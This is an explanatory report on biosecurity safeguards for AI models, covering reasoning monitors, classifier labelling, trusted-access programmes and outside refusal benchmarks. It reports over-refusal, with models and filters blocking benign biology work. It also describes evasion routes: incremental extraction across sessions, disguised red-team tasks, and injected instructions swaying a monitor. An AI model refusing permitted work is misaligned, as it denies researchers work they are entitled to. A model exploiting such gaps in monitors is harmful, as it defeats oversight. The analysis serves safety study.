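A reasoning monitor is a second model that writes out its reasoning, so it will nearly always use more computing power per conversation than a probe that reuses the main model's own calculations. The published figures are hard to compare, however. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the main model, and its final 2026 design added about 1%. OpenAI's figure covers several kinds of harm and includes launches where it deliberately used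 a lot of computing power at first, while Anthropic's figures cover fewer subjects.

The same reasoning takes time, because a reasoning monitor has to finish writing before it produces a verdict, whereas Anthropic's output classifiers can stop an answer midway. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a check may delay a response, and that a delay does not mean they have broken the rules. To avoid the wait, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in parallel with the answer and intervenes if the monitor finds a problem, but users may see some restricted content first. With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI acknowledges that such content could appear briefly in a summary of the model's reasoning or in the record of its actions, even if the system then blocks the final answer. OpenAI considers these fragments unlikely to be detailed enough to do much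 harm.

A trained classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, and the developer can adjust the threshold in small steps. A reasoning model usually generates its reasoning with some randomness, so it may put a borderline text in different categories on different runs. The developer can run it several times and take the majority result, but that multiplies the computing required. A trained classifier can still be consistently wrong, for example if it has learned to flag every mention of a virus.

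A model that follows written instructions may also follow instructions hidden in the text it is checking. In a related test, OpenAI measured how often models resisted user messages designed to make them produce a phrase that higher-priority instructions had forbidden. The smaller safeguard model resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the model it was built from. The larger one resisted 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0%. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, a use it advises against, so these are not error rates for classification. But they suggest that a developer should test whether instructions hidden in the text under review can change the verdict.

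The strongest argument for giving the policy to the model directly is that the policy is easier to revise. A developer who wants to add an exception for makers of live vaccines can edit the text, and the new rule applies from the next conversation. With a trained classifier, the developer would have to write new examples and train it again. OpenAI uses this flexibility at launches, often starting with a strict policy and adjusting it as the company learns more about the risks in real use.

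A developer that edits the policy still has to run the monitor on a set of labelled conversations before and after the change, because the new wording may alter verdicts on cases its drafters weren't thinking about. The model may also keep habits from its training. For example, if it learned from the judgments of experts who always restricted detailed virology, it might continue to do so after the policy allows some of it.

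The policy text must also be clear enough to apply. The developer of a trained classifier decides what a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" means when generating examples, but a reasoning monitor has to interpret the phrase again in every conversation. Reviewers can at least see how the monitor interprets it. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, its policy text and its monitors' written reasoning, which made it easier for the institute to find weaknesses.

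For biology, these considerations favour combining a small classifier with a reasoning monitor. Traffic is too heavy for the monitor to check everything, but the difficult cases depend on exceptions and degrees of detail that a small classifier may handle badly. OpenAI's topical classifier only has to recognise biology, so it needs no retraining when the policy on dual-use work changes. The monitor applies the part of the policy that is likely to change. This works only if the topical classifier has very high recall, because anything it misses never reaches the monitor.

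### Using a policy-reading model to label data

A developer can also use the slow model to produce training labels for a fast one. OpenAI lists labelling among the tasks that suit gpt-oss-safeguard, particularly when the quality of the labels matters more than speed. The process could work as follows:

1. The developer collects unlabelled texts, either real conversations it may use or synthetic ones.
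2. The policy-reading model receives the policy with each text and records a category, such as open, dual-use or prohibited.
3. The developer runs the model more than once on each text and sends those with conflicting labels to experts, along with a random sample of the rest.
4. A small classifier trains on the corrected labels, and the developer tests it on separate cases that experts have labelled.

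These labels are based on what a text contains, so they can correct inherited labels that are wrong because the writing model strayed from its instruction. After a policy change, the developer can also relabel the old texts under the new wording and write new examples only where the collection has too few.

Anthropic used a closely related method for its 2026 probe, but the soft labels came from a classifier trained on examples rather than from a model applying the full policy text.

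The small classifier will learn the larger model's mistakes too. If a developer had used OpenAI's July 2025 monitor to label the difficult cases it was tested on, about 35% of the texts labelled as restricted would have been acceptable, and 16% of the restricted texts would have been labelled harmless. These cases are near the boundary, where the small classifier most needs accurate examples. Running the monitor several times would not reveal an error that it makes every time, so experts also need to check some of the labels on which all its runs agree.

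## Why the tiers blur when rules become labels

Labels can mix up a policy's tiers even when the policy defines them clearly. Careless data generation causes some of the mixing, and developers can reduce it with checks like HaloGuard's. Other causes are harder to remove, because a label assigns one category to one text, but the harm depends on how much an answer adds, who receives it and what that person has already learned.

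### Topics stand in for detail

Developers write rules about topics because a language model can easily generate texts on a topic and a reviewer can easily check them. But a single topic can cover very different levels of detail. A health agency can explain to the public in a paragraph how influenza viruses adapt to new hosts, while a research group can spend years on the same subject. If the developer puts this topic in the open tier, detailed research help gets the label "allowed", and if the developer restricts it, a journalist's question about bird flu gets the label "restricted". Splitting the rule into overviews and detailed help solves much of the problem for answers, but a short request may fit either half.

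Detail can also build up over several answers. The remaining risks OpenAI lists for ChatGPT agent include users asking for slightly more each time, or combining harmless answers from separate sessions into something riskier. A labeller who sees the answers one at a time could correctly mark each one "allowed".

OpenAI considers this risk low because novices gained little from the agent in a test. The participants, who had scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology, took two one-hour quizzes on making dangerous biological agents, one with ordinary online resources and one with ChatGPT agent. On one topic, they averaged 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, they averaged 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. The study was large enough to detect only a large effect, of about 0.6 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. A one-hour quiz is also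 a poor test of gradual accumulation, since OpenAI's threat model involves attackers who work for weeks or months.

### Honest work in the restricted tier

Most people who make requests in the dual-use tier have good reasons, unlike those in the weaponization tier. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request about growing a virus for a vaccine, and one of them intends harm. Labeling the request "restricted" would be wrong for 999 of them, but labeling it "allowed" would miss the one person it is most important to catch.

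A user's stated purpose is of limited help in choosing a label. Anthropic argues that users who are open about malicious intent are often unsophisticated, because capable malicious users present their work as ordinary research. Some users may not know the purpose of their own work. Most of the thousands of researchers employed by Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

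Anthropic met this problem in May 2026, when its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application was for gain-of-function research (altering an organism to give it a new or stronger property) on how chikungunya spreads and escapes immunity. Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, causes fever and severe pain that can last for months. It has no licensed treatment, and Anthropic accepts that similar research could lead to better vaccines and medicines. Such research could also make the virus more dangerous.

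Anthropic's investigators were suspicious partly because the application suggested that the work would take place at a military research institute, though with civilian researchers. The company traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and it banned the associated accounts. The platform's operator regained access within days, and Claude later helped edit written outputs of the chikungunya research. Anthropic infers that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal.

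None of this establishes what the research was for. Military institutes also develop vaccines, and people might use a forbidden route to Claude for any kind of research. Anthropic says it is not claiming that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company withheld names and institutions partly because it was unsure of the researchers' aims.

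A labeller working from OpenAI's published definitions could still classify the request fairly easily. Modifying a self-replicating agent counts as high-risk dual-use whether the goal is a vaccine or a weapon, provided the help gives meaningful uplift. A classifier for the general public can therefore block the request without determining its purpose. The purpose matters when a developer wants to let some laboratories do such work but not others.

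### Few examples near the boundary

A developer who asks a model for harmful and harmless texts on a topic will probably get two groups that are easy to tell apart, with little in between. The evidence is indirect. Astroware found that generated prompts were too explicit and, without detailed instructions, too similar. The filter that Chen and colleagues chose using synthetic documents did badly on real ones. OpenAI relied on experts rather than synthetic labels for the borderline dual-use cases in its tests. This suggests that borderline cases need special effort, but none of the sources includes a count of how many a model writes without being asked for them.

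Quality checks may remove more of the borderline cases. Checks like Astroware's are meant to catch mislabelled texts, but they are also likely to catch texts that are hard to label, such as a moderately detailed answer about vaccine production.

When the training examples skip the levels next to the boundary, the labels don't determine exactly where a classifier should draw it. Suppose a developer grades answers about vaccine production from 1 (a one-sentence overview) to 5 (a complete protocol), and the policy restricts level 3 and above. The generated harmless examples are all at levels 1 and 2, and the harmful ones are at levels 4 and 5. A classifier that blocks from level 3 and one that blocks only from level 4 would both fit every training label and score 100% on test data made in the same way, but they would treat every level 3 answer in real use differently.

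The developer can ask the writing model specifically for level 3 answers. But their inherited labels are the least reliable, because a small error in the writing moves the text across the boundary. Someone who knows the biology has to read these answers.

### What expert labels can settle

The biology experts who labelled the test cases for OpenAI's reasoning monitor calibrated their judgments against one another. Calibration makes labels more consistent, so that a question about growing viruses does not change category depending on who reads it, but it cannot show that the experts' shared standard is correct.

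OpenAI acknowledges that experts do not fully agree, particularly about dual-use technologies, and that its policy boundaries may conflict with expert assessments. As a result, the company finds it hard to define what to restrict, and some high-risk content may get through. It considers the remaining risk small because its cautious policy makes refusals of harmless requests more likely. Questions on which experts disagree will therefore often end in a refusal.

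OpenAI's red-teaming gives a rough idea of how far judgments can differ. Sixteen people with relevant PhDs tried to get dangerous biological content out of ChatGPT agent. They submitted 110 sets of conversations they considered unsafe and 69 they considered safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the agent seemed too cautious. Only 16 of the 179 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds when scored against a checklist. OpenAI fixed the problem in some of those 16 cases and decided after manual review that the others contained allowed content.

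At least 94 of the 110 submissions that the expert red-teamers called unsafe therefore fell below the company's thresholds. This figure is an imperfect measure of disagreement, because the red-teamers were trying to score highly and a conversation can be unsafe in some respect without reaching a threshold for severe harm. But a developer who used the red-teamers' verdicts as labels would have trained a much stricter classifier than one who used the thresholds.

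OpenAI does not report how often its labellers agreed before they calibrated. A final consensus, such as BioTIER's specialists had to reach on every prompt, does not reveal this either. Even a published percentage would need care, because labellers sometimes agree by chance. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

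Suppose two biologists agree on 82% of examples. If each marks half of the examples as restricted, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.64. If each marks only 10% as restricted, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), and kappa is zero, meaning they agree no more often than two people labelling at random in those proportions.

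Wrong labels also limit the accuracy that a test can report. Let a be the classifier's true accuracy and e the share of test labels that are wrong. With two categories, and if the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the labellers', then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The first term covers cases where the classifier and the label are both right, and the second covers cases where they agree because both are wrong.

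| True accuracy | 5% of labels wrong | 10% of labels wrong | 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 86% | 77% |
| 90% | 86% | 82% | 74% |

A perfect classifier will score only 90% if a tenth of the labels are wrong. A measured 86% could come from a classifier that is right 95% or 90% of the time, depending on how many labels are wrong. Labelling mistakes may account for some of the restricted cases that OpenAI's monitor appeared to miss and some of its apparent false positives.

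If the same experts labelled both the training data and the test set, the test can instead overstate the classifier's accuracy. The classifier may copy the experts' mistakes and score close to 100% while being wrong on a tenth of the cases. A developer can guard against this by having different experts label the test set.

Adding labellers reduces errors caused by inattention. If three experts each mislabel 10% of the examples independently, their majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. Voting helps much less when experts disagree on principle. If two of three virologists think a certain kind of vaccine research is safe to discuss in detail, the majority label leaves out the third's objection. In such cases, a developer could record the split in the label (e.g. "two of three") and send the question back to whoever writes the policy.

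### One decision for four kinds of content

Even perfect labels lose information when the system can only block or allow. Anthropic illustrated this in August 2026 with a diagram of the biology classifier on Fable 5. The diagram orders content from left to right as clearly benign, very probably benign, dual-use, and clearly harmful. The system sends everything to the right of a single boundary to the less capable fallback model.

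At launch, Anthropic set the boundary far into benign content, which left a wide safety margin. The August revision moved the boundary closer to dual-use content, but it remains on the benign side. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The margin reflects the classifier's limits more than it reflects the policy. Few experts would call a question about someone's symptoms dual-use, but Fable 5 passed many such questions to the fallback model because the classifier could not separate them well enough from riskier ones. When the classifier improved, it stopped diverting many of the same questions, although the risk of answering them had not changed.

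The tiers blur if a developer creates the margin by labeling nearby harmless texts as restricted. Suppose 300 of 1,000 training examples are labeled restricted: 50 concern weaponization, 150 are dual-use and 100 are harmless texts in the margin. The classifier learns to give all 300 a high score. If the developer later wants to narrow the margin or give vetted researchers access, someone has to sort the 300 again, unless the developer recorded the reason for each label.

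### A second boundary for vetted users

Under trusted access, dual-use content is permitted, so the system has to separate it from weaponization. A developer cannot always do this by raising the threshold of the public classifier. Suppose that classifier gives a detailed vaccine protocol a score of 0.9 and a vaguely worded request to evade DNA screening a score of 0.7. A public threshold of 0.5 correctly blocks both. For a vetted laboratory, the system should allow the first and block the second, but any threshold high enough to allow the first also allows the second. The developer needs a classifier with separate outputs for the tiers, or some other way to enforce the boundary between dual-use content and weaponization.

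OpenAI's special access programme for the life sciences still blocks answers associated with weaponization "or other acute risks". The programme is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and what they intend to do, and continues to monitor for abuse.

OpenAI relies more on training and later review for its specialist biology model. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 with further training in the life sciences, available only to approved organisations. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions but to keep refusing malicious requests that would meaningfully help with biological weapons. Unlike OpenAI's flagship models, it has no automated monitors that block answers in real time. After granting access, OpenAI checks for misuse using automated classifiers,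 account information and, in some cases, specialist reviewers, and it can restrict or revoke access.

With this design, a false alarm need not interrupt a vaccine researcher's work. But if the model wrongly answers a weaponization request, the user may have the answer before a reviewer sees it. OpenAI is relying on its vetting to make such requests rare.

Vetting also gives reviewers an approved purpose to compare requests with. OpenAI considers both how risky an activity is and whether it still fits the customer's approved purpose. If a company approved for work on diagnostic tests starts asking for detailed help with toxins, a reviewer can notice the mismatch without guessing the company's motives. A labeller who sees the same question from an anonymous user has no approved purpose to check it against.

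OpenAI also divides the dual-use tier. Its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan for giving trusted institutions access to GPT-Rosalind and later models, excludes dangerous gain-of-function research from the approved uses. The exclusion covers planning and troubleshooting as well as doing the research, and takes its definition from a US executive order. An approved laboratory's access might therefore not cover help with a proposal like the chikungunya one. Labellers can use the official definition instead of inventing their own, but someone still has to decide whether a particular project meets it.

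Anthropic opened its equivalent more gradually. In late August 2026, it said in *Expanding support for scientists* that biologists and chemists were limited to its Opus-class models for now. It was setting up an access programme with the US government and had begun to enrol participants. Anthropic then announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that enrolment for scientists would open soon. Researchers can now apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which also covers Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as refined and more permissive for biology.

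| Programme | What it opens | What remains off limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's special access | More detailed answers on dual-use topics | Weaponization and other acute risks |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Sophisticated biology, without the usual refusals | Malicious requests that would meaningfully enable weaponization; dangerous gain-of-function research under the biodefence plan |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards | The highest-risk content, if Anthropic follows the approach it set out in September 2026 |

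The last entry is less certain than the others. In its September report, Anthropic said that safe access to advanced biology would need both trusted access and filters on the highest-risk content, but it did not list the topics those filters would cover.

Vetting moves some of the uncertainty from the request to the institution. OpenAI listed this among the remaining risks when it planned its programme, because the safety of the system would depend partly on the participants' own security. Vetting works best against impostors, and is less useful when the laboratory is real and its staff are qualified but the aim of the research is unclear, as with the chikungunya grant.

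### Whether to block the whole dual-use tier

Anthropic argues for blocking all dual-use biology on Fable 5 mainly because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Allowing every request with a plausible purpose would then mostly stop careless people, while states with weapons programmes could still get help. Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they could not find elsewhere.

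The trade-off can be written as a rough inequality. Blocking a type of request does more good than harm if

s · H > N · (1 − v) · c

- H is the harm to be expected from an attacker who gets the answer.
- s is the share of that harm which the block prevents.
- N is the number of honest people who send the same request for each attacker.
- c is the value of the answer to each honest person.
- v is the share of that value which the fallback model still provides.

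If there are 999 honest senders for each attacker, a block prevents half the harm, and the fallback answer is worth 80% of the original, then blocking is justified when the expected harm is more than about 400 times the value of one answer. It may well be that high for a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. But if the information is in every textbook, so that the block prevents only 1% of the harm, the expected harm would have to be more than about 20,000 times the value of one answer. This is one reason to leave general explanations open even when their subject is dangerous.

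Researchers can object to several of these terms. They can argue that a broad block loses a lot of value because it turns away some of the people who could do the most good with a capable model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with claims of a big lead in drug discovery and scientific research, and that AI researchers reacted angrily when they learned it would reroute questions about biology and chemistry. For a drug developer, the fallback may be worth much less than 80% of the answer, since the main reason to use Fable 5 is to do things the older model can't.

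They can also argue that blocks prevent less harm than developers hope, because a determined user can turn to a less restricted model. The evidence in Anthropic's September report is mixed. The people behind the chikungunya request quickly regained access to Claude. But in another case, Anthropic's safeguards confined a researcher working on avian influenza to its weakest models, which the company judged gave mostly clerical help. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its safeguards work.

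Anthropic agrees with part of the objection. In three of its five biology cases (a poxvirus grant, venoms and toxins), the classifier let most or all of the work through. The company says it intended this for the venom and toxin cases, because it had built the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons. It concluded that a classifier alone "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" in highly technical dual-use areas, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer advanced biology.

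The remaining dispute is largely about who gets access and how soon. Verification suits large institutions with security staff and legal departments. OpenAI's special access requires a service agreement, and GPT-Rosalind's customers must maintain administrator controls, restrict the model to authorised users and manage the risk of misuse by insiders. A three-person laboratory with a sound vaccine project may find these conditions hard to meet, and without approval it faces the same block as an anonymous user.

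## What outside tests show about where the line falls

Developers test their safeguards against their own policies, mostly on data they chose themselves. In 2026, three outside groups wrote biology prompts, sorted them by risk and recorded which ones the public versions of well-known models refused. One group also tested several openly available classifiers by themselves. Each group decided for itself what a good safeguard would block.

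### How much models differ

Marshall and colleagues sent BioTIER's 542 prompts to 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. They sent each prompt ten times, each time as a single message without tools or any attempt to disguise the request. They counted a refusal whenever the developer's API, the interface through which software reaches a model, reported a block. Otherwise, three small language models voted on whether the reply contained what the prompt had asked for. A reply that gave a general overview instead of the requested detail therefore counted as a refusal, while a detailed reply with a warning counted as an answer.

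On the 398 prompts in the two restricted sets, Catastrophe Avoidance and Biomedical DURC, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models differed much less on the 144 Related Biology prompts, which they should always answer. Most refused less than 2% of these, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 23.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21.3%.

The main results pool the two restricted sets, so they do not show whether a model treats the sets differently. Catastrophe Avoidance supplies 249 of the 398 prompts, so a model that refused all 249 and answered every Biomedical DURC prompt would score 63%. A model that refused 63% of each set would score the same but would answer many of the most dangerous questions. Only ten prompts drew refusals from every model in at least seven of the ten attempts. Nine were Catastrophe Avoidance prompts, and the tenth concerned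 a select agent.

The average for Related Biology also combines uneven refusal rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly refused about 34 of the 144 prompts, and these refusals clustered in the "close to boundary" themes, which contain only 60 prompts. If all 34 were in those themes, the model refused more than half of the harmless questions about risky subjects and none of the questions about ordinary biology. Marshall and colleagues also found that Anthropic's models refuse conceptual questions more often than other developers' models do, while the other models' refusals are more concentrated on practical questions.

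Marshall and colleagues leave one Catastrophe Avoidance theme unnamed for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it, and it accounted for 42% to 45% of the restricted prompts that the four strictest models answered. Developers may have overlooked the topic, or they may have considered it and decided to allow it.

Every open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, refused fewer than half of the restricted prompts. The strictest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1%, compared with 94% to 96% for the four strictest Claude models. Part of the gap is probably unavoidable, because a developer that releases a model's weights cannot make everyone who downloads them run a classifier too. But Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which are closed, refused only about 9% to 12%.

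SecureBio estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability, so a user refused by a strict closed model may get similar help from an open one. But Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers they received were accurate or useful. They also tested only single messages in English, without jailbreaks, so a model with a high score might still answer requests it should refuse under other conditions.

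### Why a refusal rate misranks models

A model that refuses every biology question has a perfect refusal rate on dangerous prompts, but it cannot tell them from harmless ones. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, designed a test that penalises such a model. It has 141 prompts about computational protein design, in 47 matched sets of three. Within each set, the task stays the same but the protein changes:

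- the benign prompt concerns a human protein with no biosecurity flag;
- the borderline prompt concerns a protein from a pathogen that laboratories handle at the second-highest biosafety level, or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority;
- the dual-use prompt concerns a toxin, a select agent or an organism that requires the highest biosafety level.

The prompts match closely but not exactly. In the set that Weidener and colleagues print, the wording and the software named also vary slightly. In May 2026, they sent every prompt five times to 19 models and had other language models classify the replies.

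They then calculated Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and 3.0% of the benign ones, so its J is 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 95.3% of the dual-use prompts and 91.5% of the benign ones, so its J is only 0.038. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0.

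| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | All refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |
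| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 |

Grok 4.20 has the highest J of the 19 models but ranks seventh by overall refusal rate. The two rankings differ because benign, borderline and dual-use prompts each make up a third of the total. A model that refused every borderline and dual-use prompt and no benign ones would have an overall refusal rate of 67%. Any model with a higher rate must be refusing some benign prompts.

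Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, and nearly all of the increase came from benign prompts. J fell by 65%. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression. It could also be a deliberate safety margin, which would help mainly against disguised requests. RefusalBench contains no disguised requests, so it can measure how often such a margin blocks benign prompts but not how much protection it adds.

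J also weights both kinds of mistake equally. Grok 4.20 missed 18.3% of the dual-use prompts and wrongly refused 3.0% of the benign ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed none and wrongly refused 33.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 is the better of the two if a developer considers a missed dual-use request more than about 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

The ranking depends even more on which prompts a model should refuse. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts with an openly harmful aim. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96.0% of these. If the harmful prompts replace the dual-use prompts in the formula, its J rises from 0.13 to 0.92, the second-highest of the 19 models. A developer whose policy blocks weaponization but allows dual-use research would consider the higher figure fairer.

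Hedged replies also don't fit a yes-or-no count well. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers to 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, adding caveats and leaving out some of the substance. Such a reply might be the general explanation that a policy allows, or a detailed protocol with a disclaimer. Weidener and colleagues did not assess which of these the partial answers were, and did not count them as refusals.

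### Wording and biology

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on multi-step research tasks. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published studies and invented 46 red-team tasks, which look like ordinary research but contain a danger that an agent can recognise only by analysing the biology. They tested 16 configurations, each a model plus the software that lets it use tools, and ran every task three times.

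The configurations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the red-team tasks, which contained hidden dangers. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. Configurations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals depend more on the wording of a request than on its biology. Many routine tasks contained words such as "pathogen", whereas the red-team tasks avoided the most obvious warning terms.

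The choice of tasks makes this result likely, because a filter that reacts to words will refuse more tasks from a group full of alarming words than from a group with few. The test is good evidence that current systems miss dangers that take analysis to find, but the 74% is not an estimate of how often biologists are blocked in ordinary work. Wintermute and colleagues also say that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe and that a cautious developer might refuse some of them. To show that wording causes the refusals, researchers would have to reword the same task and see whether the outcome changed.

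RefusalBench suggests that alarming names only partly explain the refusals. Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of the benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure but 83.6% of those about designing enzymes, although all the prompts concerned harmless human proteins. The systems therefore seem to respond to the type of task as well as the organism. They could still be reacting to words associated with design, which Weidener and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out.

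Wintermute and colleagues also asked the agents to judge whether each task should go ahead, rather than do it. GPT-5.5 and the Grok models correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the red-team tasks, up from 13%. But in one configuration GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the routine tasks, compared with 4% when it was asked to do them. Reasoning about risk may therefore catch a few more hidden dangers but also cause many more wrongful refusals. The team calls the improvement preliminary because the developers' filters blocked so many tasks that few reached the models.

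### Telling model refusals from classifier blocks

Most of these tests measure a whole system, so a refusal may come from the main model or from a classifier around it. A developer would fix a mistaken refusal by the model by changing its training, and one by the classifier by changing the classifier's training examples or threshold. *BioSecBench-Refusal* separates the two kinds of refusal by looking for the messages that developers' APIs return when a filter blocks a request. Filters caused most of the refusals in most configurations. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%.

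Even with such a breakdown, nobody can tell how GPT-5.5 would have responded to the tasks the filter blocked. Of 100 routine tasks, the filter blocked 40, and GPT-5.5 refused 4 of the remaining 60, or about 7%. Without the filter, it might have refused anywhere from 4 to 44 of the 100.

After Google apparently added a filter to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Marshall and colleagues found that the system's refusal rate on restricted prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its results on permitted prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points. The model itself may still refuse the same prompts as before, but the filter acts first and can conceal how the model would have responded.

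This before-and-after comparison is some of the best outside evidence that a filter can block more dangerous content without blocking much more harmless content, though Google may have changed other things at the same time. Between the same two rounds of testing, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at about 95%.

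Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90% of BioTIER's restricted prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, refused only 28.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the difference to the stricter protections that Anthropic reserves for its most capable models. Those protections include classifiers, though the two models may also have been trained differently.

RefusalBench also points to a filter. Safety policy was the recorded reason for 99.8% of the 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's models, which suggests a few standard responses rather than a fresh judgment about each prompt. Weidener and colleagues therefore treat the results as a property of the service, not of the model alone. They reached some models through hosting companies, including Amazon, and counted blocks by Amazon's own content filter as refusals, so a refusal in their data can come from a company that did not develop the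 model. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents perform biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, also counts API blocks and the agent's own refusals together.

Outside testers can't tell from an API block what caused a mistake. If a system refuses a harmless question about vaccine production, the policy may restrict the question, a training example may have the wrong label, or the developer may have set a low threshold on purpose, and the tester sees the same message in each case.

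### Open classifiers tested alone

LatchBio, a San Francisco company that sells software to biologists and helped create *BioSecBench-Refusal*, avoided part of this problem in August 2026 by testing classifiers that anyone can download. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes how six of them classified 40 routine and 33 red-team tasks from the benchmark, based on the majority result from three runs of each task.

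The newest was Shieldstral, which the French developer Mistral had released a few days earlier. It takes a written policy question and returns a score, and the user chooses the threshold. The table gives results for four of the six classifiers, with J calculated from LatchBio's figures.

| Classifier | Red-team tasks flagged | Routine tasks flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% | 0.21 |
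| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% | −0.03 |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% | −0.03 |
| Shieldstral, strictest threshold tested | 24% | More than 50% | Below −0.26 |

Llama Guard 4 did best, with about 58% of its verdicts correct. A classifier that called every task safe would have been right on 40 of the 73, or 55%. Shieldstral got at most 40 right at any threshold. Given a random red-team task and a random routine task, it scored the red-team task higher only 41% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few tasks, the margin of error on that figure is roughly 13 percentage points, so Shieldstral may be no worse than guessing here.

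The classifiers often flagged routine tasks that named a well-known disease. Five of the six flagged a project on malaria control and another on a virus that causes meningitis. Llama Guard 4 has a category that covers biological weapons, but it used that category 34 times on routine tasks and only 3 times on red-team tasks. It labeled most of the dangerous tasks it caught as misuse of computer code. A developer who used its categories to sort requests into tiers would put correctly flagged requests in the wrong tier.

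LatchBio gave Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard a three-sentence biosecurity policy that restricted "meaningful uplift" towards biological weapons and dual-use pathogens or toxins. It exempted defensive work only if the work gave no such uplift. gpt-oss-safeguard flagged the malaria project. Its written reasoning acknowledged the defensive purpose but treated any specific engineering design as meaningful uplift, without addressing whether the uplift was towards a weapon or a dual-use pathogen or toxin. A longer policy with examples might have prevented this mistake, so the error may be due to the policy as much as the classifier.

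LatchBio's test does not fully support the title of its post, because nobody asked a model to generate anything. The classifiers received only the request and its accompanying material, had no tools to analyse it, and were mostly built for general moderation. LatchBio acknowledges that some of them were trained for different tasks and that developers also use other safeguards. The results are a good reason not to rely on a general-purpose classifier for advanced biology, but they are not evidence about classifiers trained on a detailed biology constitution, such as Anthropic's, which outsiders cannot download and test in this way.

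### Tiers drawn by the testers

The testers sometimes disagree about which refusals are mistakes. In RefusalBench, a request to design a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin belongs to the dual-use tier, so refusing it improves a model's score. *BioSecBench-Refusal* includes a similar request about a snake toxin among its routine tasks, because such work resembles antivenom research, and refusing it lowers the model's score. A developer's model could not score well on both tests without treating two very similar requests differently.

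BioTIER and RefusalBench also use different kinds of biology prompts as harmless examples. GPT-5.5 answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's permitted prompts but refused 57.9% of RefusalBench's benign ones. Many of BioTIER's prompts are short conceptual questions, whereas RefusalBench's are requests for plans to design proteins. A student could therefore find that the model answers nearly all their questions, while a protein engineer finds that it refuses many of theirs.

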